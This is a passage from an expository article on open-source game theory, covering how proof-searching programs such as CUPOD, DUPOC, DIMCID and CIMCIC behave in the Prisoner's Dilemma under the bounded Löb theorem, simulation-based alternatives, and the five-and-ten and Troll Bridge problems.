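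For FairBots with a length limit, Levine proposes to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and then to calculate a threshold using "the repaired cooperation argument". He doesn't explain in the problem statement what needed repair. Internal domination is most naturally read as the condition at line 7, that S itself proves that the budget outgrows the cost of the argument. On that reading, the repaired argument is the usual one with this condition added, and the machine-checked proof already supplies it for one system, though without explicit numbers. But perhaps we shouldn't read too much into the wording. Levine refers readers to an online collection for the background to his problems, and he wrote when announcing it that Claude and GPT had generated its more than 100 pages of open problems while he was working on the survey.

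He also suggests an experiment that could come before any general theorem. One could take a weak proof system and two specific programs, run the bounded searches, and record the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate. Repeating this with longer programs would show how quickly the threshold grows with program length.

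## Two lenient programs that prove their own defection

The bounded theorem settles what happens when CUPOD(*k*) meets its own copy. In pseudocode, the whole program is:

```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's source code:
    for each string of at most k characters, shorter strings first:
        if the string is a valid proof that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
            return D
    return C
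```

The program is lenient because its last line makes it cooperate whenever the search fails, whether the opponent cooperates or the budget was too small for the search to prove that the opponent defects.

Against CooperateBot, the budget makes no difference. CooperateBot cooperates and S is sound, so no string of any length proves that it defects. CUPOD(10) and CUPOD(10⁹) both find no proof and cooperate, and both players get 2. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates because its budget is too small for a proof, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds one and defects. Duclaux and colleagues sort the outcomes in their Lean library in the same way. Some outcomes hold at every budget, because a false statement has no proof. Others hold only from some budget upwards, because a true statement may have a proof of unknown length.

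The opponent can also be another CUPOD(*k*). Critch and colleagues ask what happens in this case when *k* = 10¹², which is about 200 million pages by their estimate of page length.

### Three arguments for cooperation

They describe three ways in which people try to work out the answer. All of them point to cooperation.

One approach is to start with small budgets and work up, as one might solve a game with many rounds by first solving shorter ones. This doesn't work because CUPOD(*k*) searches for a proof about CUPOD(*k*), and what CUPOD(*k* − 1) does has no bearing on it. The question may then look too hard for any short proof to answer, in which case the search would fail and the program would cooperate. But the failure of one method doesn't mean that no short proof exists. The bounded theorem covers all large budgets in a single proof, without working up from small ones. The small cases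 are also misleading. A proof has to contain the sentence it proves, so any CUPOD(*k*) whose budget is too small to hold that sentence, such as CUPOD(10), can't prove anything about its copy and cooperates with it, and someone who worked through the cases in order would see a long run of cooperation.

Only one answer is possible for CUPOD(*k*), although both fit its code on a quick reading, as in the opening puzzle. A program that prints the trillionth digit of π is likewise compatible with all ten digits on a quick reading. We can't tell from the code of CUPOD(*k*) alone which strings are valid proofs, because that depends on the axioms and rules of S. Those axioms and rules exclude one of the two answers, as they did for Henkin's sentence. People who consider only the code see nothing to favour either answer, so they expect the default action, which is C. (The printed version of this argument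 mixes up C and D.)

The most popular argument is again the infinite regress, which Critch and colleagues compare to a program that keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. The argument is correct about proofs that write out CUPOD(*k*)'s run step by step, but, as with FairBot, a proof doesn't have to do that. Any proof about CUPOD(*k*) has to mention the number *k*, so it has at least log *k* symbols, and the program rejects far more than *k* shorter strings before it reaches one that long. A step-by-step proof would have to record all of those rejections, so it can't fit into *k* symbols.

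These arguments share the conclusion that CUPOD(*k*) cooperates with its copy because its defection has no finite proof. Critch and colleagues call this the "no-proof conjecture", and it is false for large *k*.

### The proof that the search finds

Let p[k] be "CUPOD(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)". We can see from the code that if p[k] has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the program finds one and defects. S can verify this for every *k* at once:

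⊢ ∀k > 0 (□<sub>k</sub>p[k] → p[k]).

This is the hypothesis of the parametric bounded Löb theorem with *f*(*k*) = *k*, so S proves p[k] for all large *k*. As with DUPOC(*k*), the proof for a particular large *k* fits within the budget, so both programs find a proof and defect.

When the two programs run, each generates strings and passes them to the proof checker. Nearly all are gibberish, and a few are valid proofs of something else. Eventually each program reaches a valid proof that ends in "CUPOD(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)", so it stops and returns D. The proof was valid before anyone started the programs. It proves that they will defect, and they defect because they find it. Neither program waits for the other or sees what it returns.

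If p[k] has a proof of *any* length, it also has one of at most *k* symbols. Suppose S had a proof of p[k] with far more than *k* symbols. Since S is sound, p[k] would be true, so the program would defect. It defects only if its search succeeds, so p[k] would also have a proof of at most *k* symbols. In the match against DefectBot, by contrast, the statement that DefectBot defects is true and provable, but ten characters are too few to prove it. When CUPOD(10) plays its copy, it cooperates, so there is no proof of defection of any length.

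### How short is a short proof?

Critch and colleagues describe the proof of defection as "fairly short". As with DUPOC, its length is a fixed number of symbols plus a constant times log *k*, so it fits within the budget once *k* is large enough. Raising the budget from 10¹² to 10²⁴ makes the space available for the proof a trillion times larger, but the number takes only 80 binary digits to write instead of 40, so the proof grows by only 40 symbols for each place where the budget appears in it.

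"Short" therefore means short compared with a large *k*. The example uses *k* = 10¹², but neither Critch and colleagues nor Duclaux and colleagues calculate a threshold for this match, so strictly speaking we don't know what CUPOD(10¹²) does against its copy.

### The suspicious program cooperates

The bounded theorem requires only that the programs act on a proof they find, whether by defecting or cooperating. This is why DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy for large *k*.

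At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the question about DUPOC. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got it wrong at first, himself included. But he also counts as wrong people who predicted cooperation for a bad reason, such as that cooperating would be better for both programs.

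The percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they come from speakers' informal reports, and people who discuss a question in groups don't give independent answers. Still, nearly everyone made the same mistake, usually for the same reason, the infinite regress. The figures are all for DUPOC, so we don't know how many people would get CUPOD wrong.

Many readers also expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC, because CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The table shows what each does with a budget of 10 and with a budget above all the relevant thresholds.

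| Program | Opponent | Budget of 10 | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | CooperateBot | C | C |
| **CUPOD** | DefectBot | C | D |
| **CUPOD** | Its copy | C | D |
| **DUPOC** | CooperateBot | D | C |
| **DUPOC** | DefectBot | D | D |
| **DUPOC** | Its copy | D | C |

With a tiny budget, neither program can prove anything, so CUPOD cooperates with everyone and DUPOC defects against everyone. Two CUPODs then get 2 each and two DUPOCs get 1 each, as most people would expect. With a large budget, the results are reversed, because two CUPODs defect against each other, as they would against DefectBot, and two DUPOCs cooperate, as they would with CooperateBot.

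This happens because CUPOD's proof search can make only defection self-fulfilling. CUPOD defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so if there is a short enough proof that both copies defect, they do. A proof that both cooperate would have no such effect, because CUPOD doesn't look for one and wouldn't act on it. CUPOD cooperates only when its search fails, and against a copy of itself the search succeeds.

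CUPOD is guaranteed never to exploit its opponent, meaning that it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Mutual defection is consistent with this guarantee because each copy defects against a program that also defects. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with it too, so the guarantee doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

A pair of CUPODs with large budgets isn't a program equilibrium. If either player replaced its CUPOD with CooperateBot, both players would get 2 instead of 1, since there would be no proof of defection for the remaining CUPOD to find. A player who switched to DUPOC instead would get more than 2, though showing this takes a different kind of argument. A pair of DUPOCs is an equilibrium, for the same reason that a pair of FairBots is.

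Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations which expect to become more transparent should first adopt policies more like DUPOC's. Their concern is that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If both then become transparent, each may conclude that the other is going to defect, and so defect itself. The advice is reasonable if a confident prediction of defection is enough to make each organisation defect, and if each knows this about the other. The theorem gives no reason to expect trouble between organisations that would respond to such a prediction by contacting each other.

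### Programs that are not copies

Self-play is a special case of a more general result in Critch's preprint, which covers any two programs that respond suitably to proofs of cooperation. Let A<sub>k</sub> be a program with budget *k*, and let *G* be an increasing function that provides an extra allowance for opponents with long source code. Critch calls the program *G*-fair if, for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters, S proves

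□<sub>k+G(ℓ)</sub>(the opponent cooperates with A<sub>k</sub>) → A<sub>k</sub> cooperates with the opponent.

A *G*-fair program cooperates whenever a proof that its opponent cooperates fits within the budget plus the allowance. By Critch's robust cooperation theorem, if *G* grows fast enough, then for any two *G*-fair programs A and B there is a threshold *r* such that A<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>n</sub> cooperate with each other whenever *m* and *n* are both greater than *r*. The programs may have different authors, languages and budgets.

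The allowance doesn't have to be huge. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* requires *G*(ℓ) to exceed 6*f*(2<sup>ℓ</sup>), where *f* is the length limit in the bounded theorem. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, we can let *f*(*k*) be (log *k*)², so *G*(ℓ) only has to exceed 6ℓ². For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, the allowance has to exceed six million characters.

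The proof applies the bounded theorem to a statement about infinitely many matches. Let p[k] be "for all *m* and *n* greater than *k*, A<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>n</sub> cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols.
2. Choose any *m* and *n* greater than *k*. A few more lines, which contain the numerals for *m* and *n*, turn the proof into one that A<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>n</sub> cooperate.
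3. The longer proof still fits within both programs' budgets and allowances. The code of A<sub>m</sub> has to contain the number *m*, so it has more than log *m* characters, and B<sub>n</sub>'s allowance for it therefore exceeds 6*f*(*m*). The same holds the other way round.
4. Both programs are *G*-fair, so they cooperate. This is true of every such *m* and *n*, so p[k] is true.
5. S can carry out this argument for all large *k*, so by the bounded theorem it proves p[k] for all large *k*.

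*G*-fairness requires a program to cooperate under certain conditions, but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is *G*-fair because it cooperates with everyone, but this also means that anyone can exploit it. DUPOC with the extra allowance is both *G*-fair and unexploitable.

CUPOD is not *G*-fair, even though it cooperates with every program that cooperates with it. If it were, then for large *k* it would cooperate with its copy, and we have just seen that it defects. *G*-fairness requires S to *prove* the implication. For CUPOD, S would have to rule out a proof that the opponent defects, and it can't do that without assuming its own consistency. DUPOC avoids this difficulty because it acts directly on the proof of cooperation.

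Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC rewards programs for being easy to understand as well as for cooperating. If an opponent would cooperate but its code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove this within its budget, DUPOC defects. The researchers ask under what conditions a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every program rewards cooperation it can verify.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs, including CUPOD and DUPOC. The simulation matches programs at random, and those that score above average become more common. From every starting population they sampled, the programs ended up cooperating fully. In some runs only DUPOC survived. In most, it shared the population with CooperateBot and a program modelled on "tit for tat". The survivors they describe don't include CUPOD. Two of the outcomes in their payoff table depend on an unproved assumption about proof lengths,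 but under the opposite assumption 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging for DUPOC, but a simulation of eight hand-picked programs is weak evidence about evolution in general.

### The cost of the search

Even if the threshold is modest, the search as written would be hopeless. The code by Critch and colleagues builds its strings from Python's 100 printable characters, so there are 100<sup>n</sup> strings of length *n*. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ strings per second since the Big Bang would have finished only the strings of up to 17 characters.

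Critch and colleagues reply that they chose this order only to keep the analysis simple. The bounded theorem depends on which strings the program searches, but not on their order. If both DUPOCs tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Practical theorem provers already use rules of thumb to search in promising places. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs built on such a prover could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and leave this as an open problem.

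The reply shows that exponential time isn't essential to the result, but trying the right proof first requires knowing roughly what the opponent looks like. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that a program accepting more varied opponents will take longer to verify them. Also, if the proof quotes the program's entire source code, the program can't store it, because the proof would be longer than the program that contains it. The program would have to assemble the proof from its own source code when it runs.

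More importantly, a better search order helps only when there is a proof to find. DUPOC must try every string within its budget before it defects against DefectBot, and CUPOD must do the same before it cooperates with CooperateBot. A practical version would need another way to stop early, or a much smaller budget.

### Simulating the opponent instead

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it, but two programs that run each other may never stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program called εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move.

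When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain ends at each step with probability ε, so it ends eventually with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε calls. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

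The price is a small amount of exploitation. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* gets an average of

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is less than one half, this is highest when *q* = 1, so the best response is to always cooperate. At ε = 0.01, DefectBot gets 1.02 on average, while a program that always cooperates gets 2. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the chain longer.

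The regress argument is tempting because the outcome of a chain of simulations does depend on what the last program does when it stops simulating. If εGroundedFairBot ended the chain by defecting, both copies would always defect. By contrast, a program whose proof search succeeds never uses its default action.

| Action without evidence about the opponent | Two copies that simulate each other | Two copies that search for proofs |
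|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Both cooperate | Both defect (CUPOD) |
| **Defect** | Both defect | Both cooperate (DUPOC) |

People who predict that CUPOD will cooperate and DUPOC will defect are giving the right answer for programs that simulate.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, argue that simulation is more practical. Simulating programs are easy to write, and they work even against opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. Critch and colleagues maintain that proofs can take less computation, because one well-chosen proof can replace a whole chain of simulations. At ε = 0.01 the chain has 100 calls on average, so a proof could save considerable computation. For now, though, only the simulating program is easy to run.

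Neither approach guarantees an answer in time. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no result by then. It can cooperate with εGroundedFairBot, but defects if the chain of simulations takes too long.

Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each program simulates both of the others, each call leads to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. This is more than one when ε is below one half, so the calls can multiply without end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem but may not provide enough information. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may have been punishing a defection by player 3 that it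 saw in its own simulation.

Their solution is to let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate all the others at earlier steps, and the process stops at a known depth. In equilibrium, such programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulating programs can't achieve everything that programs like CliqueBot can.

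The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) also discusses programs of the two kinds playing each other. Suppose DUPOC(*k*) plays εGroundedFairBot, and S has a short proof that both cooperate whatever the random numbers are. DUPOC finds a proof and cooperates. εGroundedFairBot either cooperates immediately or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates too. The statement that both cooperate is therefore self-fulfilling, and for large *k* both programs cooperate.

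CUPOD(*k*) cooperates without such an argument, because it defects only if it finds a proof that εGroundedFairBot is certain to defect. εGroundedFairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so no such proof exists in a sound system. CUPOD therefore cooperates at every budget, and so does εGroundedFairBot.

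## Proofs that come true by making a condition false

DUPOC and CUPOD search for a proof that the opponent will take a certain action. Often it is more useful to ask a conditional question, such as what the other player will do *if I cooperate*, or how much I will get *if I take the second option*. Programs that search for proofs of conditional statements are easy to write, but because of what "if" means in formal logic, some of them do the opposite of what the programmer intended.

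In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Logicians call this the material conditional, and the arrow → has had this meaning throughout. Suppose a shop never opens on Sundays. The statement "if the shop opens this Sunday, it will give away all its stock" is then true, even if the owner has no intention of giving anything away.

Now suppose a program searches for a proof of "if I do A, then B", and avoids doing A if it finds one.

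1. Suppose the conditional has a proof within the program's budget *k*.
2. The program finds a proof, so it does not do A.
3. Since A is false, the conditional is true.

These steps use only the program's code, so S can carry them out for every *k* at once:

⊢ ∀k (□<sub>k</sub>(A → B) → (A → B)).

The conditional is therefore self-fulfilling. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S proves it for all large *k*, and the proof is short enough for the program to find, so the program avoids A. The argument uses no information about B.

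B can even be 0 = 1. The conditional then amounts to "I will not do A". If A is cooperating, this is the program from the opening puzzle, which defects if it finds a proof that it will defect.

### DIMCID defects against everyone

Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID(*k*), for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It is meant to defect first against an opponent that would exploit it.

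One exercise, marked "easy", is to work out what DIMCID does against CooperateBot and DefectBot. According to a footnote, it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. The first answer looks obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that this answer is wrong for large budgets. Let A be "DIMCID(*k*) cooperates" and B be "the opponent defects". DIMCID avoids A when it finds a proof of A → B, so the three steps above apply, and DIMCID defects. It gets 3 and CooperateBot gets 0, so a program designed to protect itself from exploitation exploits an opponent that always cooperates. The proof it finds is valid, and the conclusion, "If DIMCID(*k*) cooperates, CooperateBot defects", is true because DIMCID(*k*) does not cooperate.

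The same happens with every other opponent, since the argument never uses B. The threshold for *k* depends on the opponent, because the proof has to mention the opponent's code. Below the threshold, the outcome can differ. DIMCID(10) can't prove anything, so it cooperates with CooperateBot, in line with the footnote, but also with DefectBot, contrary to the footnote.

The printed proof by Duclaux and colleagues skips a small step. They apply the bounded theorem to the sentence "DIMCID defects". Turning a proof of this sentence into a proof of the conditional takes a few more symbols, which might not fit if the first proof already fills the budget. Applying the theorem to the conditional itself, as above, avoids the problem.

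Critch and colleagues came close to the general result. They proved that, for large *k*, DIMCID(*k*) and its opponent both defect when the opponent is CUPOD(*k*) or a copy of DIMCID(*k*). In both cases, they applied the bounded theorem to the sentence "both programs defect". That sentence is false when the opponent is CooperateBot, which may be why they missed that DIMCID's defection doesn't depend on the opponent.

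The 2022 exercise contradicts a correct result that its first author, Critch, had published about six years earlier. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, he introduced a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. This is DIMCID without the length limit. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* uses Löb's theorem to show that IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot, then points out that the proof uses no facts about CooperateBot, so IndignationBot behaves just like DefectBot. In the fourth post, which announced his 2016 preprint, Critch added that versions with a length limit also defect against CooperateBot "and everyone else".

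Even someone who knew the result easily made this mistake, which shows how misleading the code is. Critch agrees that the code fails to express indignation. Changing "if" to "and" doesn't help. Suppose a program defects only if it proves "I cooperate *and* my opponent defects". If it found such a proof, it would defect, making the sentence false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, and the program always cooperates, even with DefectBot. In the "if" version, by contrast, defecting makes the sentence true whatever the opponent does.

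### Why CIMCIC is different

Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC(*k*), which cooperates if it finds a proof that *if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates*, and defects otherwise. Its code looks like DIMCID's with the opponent's action and the program's response each reversed. One might expect the same shortcut to make CIMCIC cooperate with everyone.

The same argument doesn't work for CIMCIC, because CIMCIC responds to a proof by making the "if" part of its conditional *true*. If the conditional has a proof within the budget, CIMCIC finds one and cooperates. The conditional is then true only if the opponent also cooperates, which nothing in CIMCIC's code guarantees. To apply Löb's theorem, we would need some fact about the opponent.

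For the same reason, CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, S has proved the conditional, which is true because S is sound. CIMCIC's cooperation makes the "if" part true, so the opponent cooperates too.

Some opponents do provide the missing fact. Suppose CIMCIC plays DUPOC, and S has a short proof that both cooperate. A few more lines extend it to a proof of CIMCIC's conditional, and a few others to a proof that CIMCIC cooperates, which is what DUPOC searches for. Both programs then cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues leave room for the extra lines by setting *f*(*k*) to half of *k* in the bounded theorem, and conclude that both programs cooperate for large *k*.

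They use the same argument for CIMCIC against its copy, but Löb's argument is needed only when the two programs have different code. For exact copies, the conditional is "if CIMCIC(*k*) cooperates with CIMCIC(*k*), then CIMCIC(*k*) cooperates with CIMCIC(*k*)". This has the form "if *p* then *p*", which S can prove in a line or two. The programs therefore avoid the stand-off that can arise when two people both say "I'll do it if you will".

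By contrast, in the levels used earlier for programs without a length limit, □φ holds at a level exactly when φ holds at every lower level, so everything is provable at level 0.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IndignationBot against CooperateBot** | D | D | D |
| **CIMCIC against CooperateBot** | C | C | C |
| **CIMCIC against DefectBot** | C | D | D |

At level 0, both programs find the proof they search for. IndignationBot therefore defects, which makes its conditional true at level 0, so it also defects at level 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every higher level. CIMCIC cooperates at level 0, which makes its conditional false there if the opponent is DefectBot, so at every higher level it finds no proof and defects.

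If S is sound, it can't have a proof of CIMCIC's defection that fits comfortably within CIMCIC's budget, even when CIMCIC does defect. Such a proof would refute the "if" part of "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates", so that statement would also have a short proof. CIMCIC would find that proof and cooperate, which means S would have proved something false.

### Five dollars or ten

The same problem can arise without an opponent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent is offered a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and can keep only one. It wants as much money as possible, and it has its own source code and a description of the offer.

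The textbook approach is to treat the outcome as a function of the action, put in "five" and "ten", and compare the results. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant question this approach in *Embedded Agency* (2019), their survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. In traditional models, they write, this function is known and the agent never has to reason about itself. An agent inside its environment has to treat itself as one more object there. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's choice is therefore a fact about a program, and S can prove things about that program as it can about any other.

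Here is a simple agent that compares its options by searching for proofs:

```
FIVE_OR_TEN(k):
    search all strings of at most k characters for a proof of:
        "if I take five, I get $5, and if I take ten, I get $0"
    if the search finds a proof:
        take five
    otherwise:
        take ten
```

The design seems cautious because the agent takes the $10 bill unless it can prove that the smaller bill is the better choice, and whoever takes the $10 bill gets $10. Let φ be the sentence that the agent tries to prove.

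1. Suppose φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols.
2. The agent finds a proof and takes five.
3. By the terms of the offer, it gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. It does not take ten, so the second half is true too.
5. S can carry out steps 1 to 4 for every *k*, so φ is self-fulfilling. By the bounded theorem, for large *k*, φ has a proof that fits in the budget.

The agent therefore takes five dollars when it could have had ten. It has made no logical error. "If I take ten, I get $0" is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take ten. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof like this one, whose claim about a rejected action is true only because the agent rejects it.

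The derivation depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. In step 2, S has to prove that a proof of φ leads the agent to take five. This is easy if the agent considers only φ, or if it tries all the comparisons in which five does better before any in which ten does better. Suppose instead that it searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first proof of any comparison between the two bills. The correct comparison, in which five pays $5 and ten pays $10, follows directly from the terms of the offer. Its proof should be shorter than one that needs Löb's argument, so the agent takes ten. S also can't carry out step 2 unless it proves that no proof in favour of ten comes up first.

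A different rule avoids the problem without relying on the lengths of proofs. The agent searches for every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this amount", then takes the action with the highest provable amount. *Troll Bridge*, a forum post by Demski about a related problem, says that this rule removes the spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten. The agent can prove that ten pays $10, so also proving that ten pays nothing would not make it choose five. Only a proof that five pays more than $10 could do that. But the agent would then take five and get $5, so S would have proved a falsehood. As with CIMCIC, acting on the proof makes the "if" part true, so the rest of the conditional has to be true as well.

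### Doing what you have proved you will not do

Another repair is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Before it compares its options, the agent searches for a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately, whatever the consequences. Researchers call this the chicken rule.

If we add the rule to FIVE_OR_TEN(*k*) and give the new search a budget of 2*k*, the derivation above fails at step 2. A proof of φ no longer guarantees that the agent takes five, because the agent may first find a proof that it won't take ten, and therefore take ten. To rule this out, S would have to show that it has no such proof, and a system generally can't show this about itself with a short proof.

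If S is sound, we can also show that the repaired agent takes ten when *k* is large:

1. Suppose φ had a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then S would prove that taking ten pays $0.
2. S can also prove, in a few lines, that taking ten pays $10, because those are the terms of the offer.
3. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that the agent doesn't take ten. For large *k*, it has fewer than 2*k* symbols.
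4. The agent would find a proof of this and take ten, so S would have proved a falsehood.

Since S is sound, φ has no proof of at most *k* symbols. The chicken rule never applies either, because the agent would falsify any proof that triggered it. The comparison search therefore fails, and the agent takes ten. The rule works even though the agent never applies it. Step 3 depends on the larger budget. If both searches had budget *k*, a spurious proof could fit while the proof that triggers the chicken rule was slightly too long.

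This protection has several drawbacks. First, the extra search always fails, so the agent must check every string of up to 2*k* characters before it can do anything else. DUPOC also exhausts its search when it plays DefectBot, but the repaired agent does so against every opponent.

Second, the agent becomes hard to predict for anyone who relies on short proofs in S. Suppose we add the chicken rule to a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and S has a short proof that the program cooperates. Then S also has a short proof that it doesn't defect, so the rule makes it defect, and S has proved a falsehood. Any proof that the program cooperates must therefore be too long for its own search to find. A DUPOC with a smaller budget can't find such a proof either, so it defects, even if the program would have cooperated. For the same reason, an agent with this rule can't make plans that depend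 on short proofs about its own later choices.

Finally, the rule doesn't depend on how good or bad an action is. If S is inconsistent, it proves for every action that the agent won't take it, so the agent takes whichever action it checks first. That may be harmless when the options are two banknotes, but a third option could be to burn both. We have good reason to think that PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency, and this lets a troll exploit the rule.

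### Troll Bridge

An agent can cross a bridge with a troll underneath or wade through the stream. If it crosses, it gets 10 if S is consistent, but if S is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Wading gets it 0. In the story, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

| | S is consistent | S is inconsistent |
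|---|---|---|
| **Cross the bridge** | 10 | −10 |
| **Take the stream** | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, the rule that solved the five-and-ten problem. Here the rule simplifies to crossing if S proves "if I cross, I get 10" and taking the stream otherwise. Like CIMCIC, this agent has the chicken rule built in. If S proves that the agent won't cross, S also proves "if I cross, I get 10", because S refutes the "if" part, and so the agent crosses.

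Let θ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose S proves θ, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if S proves that crossing pays 10. S also proves θ, so it proves that crossing would pay both 10 and −10. Hence S proves that the agent does not cross.
3. S also proves that the agent *does* cross. It has a proof that crossing pays 10, and by D3 it can prove that this proof exists. From the agent's code, it can prove that the agent crosses if such a proof exists.
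4. S is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. Now drop the supposition that the agent crosses. If S proves θ, then *if* the agent crosses, it gets −10. So if S proves θ, θ is true.
6. S can carry out steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves θ.

The agent therefore has a proof that crossing leads to disaster. If S is consistent, it doesn't prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent takes the stream and gets 0. Adding a separate search for proofs that the agent won't cross doesn't help. If that search succeeded, S would prove that the agent doesn't cross. S would also prove that the agent does cross, because the agent responds to such a proof by crossing, so S would again be inconsistent.

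The same result appears on the levels, where S is inconsistent only at level 0.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | Crosses | Takes the stream | Takes the stream |
| **Payoff** | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At level 0, the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. "If I cross, I get 10" is therefore false at level 0, so the agent has no proof of it at any higher level. The agent crosses only at level 0, where the bridge explodes, so θ holds at every level. S therefore proves that the agent crosses exactly when S is inconsistent.

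This problem is harder to solve than five-and-ten, where the agent could find the correct payoff for ten in the terms of the offer. Here, S can't prove that crossing is safe, because it would have to prove its own consistency, and the chicken rule itself gives a reason to expect the worst outcome from crossing.

### An agent that could have taken the risk

Refusing to cross is not obviously a mistake for this agent, because it acts only on proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski accepts this and objects only to the agent's reasoning. He argues that the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, rather than certain that the bridge would explode.

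A second version of the problem makes the refusal itself look wrong. The agent now assigns probabilities to statements, with probability 0 for anything that S refutes. It follows these rules in order:

- If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses.
- If the probability that it takes the stream is 0, it takes the stream.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and takes the stream if they are equal.

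The first two rules are a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. They are also useful because the expected payoff of an action is undefined if the action has probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the first rule causes the agent to cross.

This agent also takes the stream. A 99% chance that crossing is safe would give crossing an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, far more than the agent gets from the stream, but the agent can't keep that estimate. Suppose S proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses. It can't be crossing for the expected payoff, since a provable −10 is worse than 0. So it must be crossing because of the first rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if S proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10, and Löb's theorem gives S a proof of it. The agent has to give probability 1 to what S proves,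 so it assigns crossing an expected payoff of −10.

The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss from an explosion was. Even if it lost only 0.000001 units of utility in an explosion and gained 10 from a safe crossing, it would still refuse, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses. An agent that crossed because of the expected utility would have been safe.

Making the agent cross at random now and then, so that it can see that the bridge is safe, doesn't help either. As *Troll Bridge* points out, a random crossing is also a crossing for no good reason, so a suitable troll blows up the bridge on those occasions, and a similar proof still works. An agent that learns from experience without using proofs might also do badly against such a troll, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses every time and gets its 10. The refusal of agents that use proofs is strange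 because no amount of initial optimism would prevent it.

### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

In the replies to the post, one reader defended the proof-based agent by restating its argument informally. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved that its own system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent should not cross. Another reader added that the agent is right about itself, since anyone who knew its code and saw it start across the bridge should infer that S is inconsistent and expect the bridge to blow up.

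Demski answered with an example from chess. You can force checkmate in four moves by moving your queen into danger. But you reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you expect the move to fail and don't play it. Inferring a bad player from a bad-looking move is sound enough when we watch somebody else, but here it makes you reject a winning move that you could have worked out and played.

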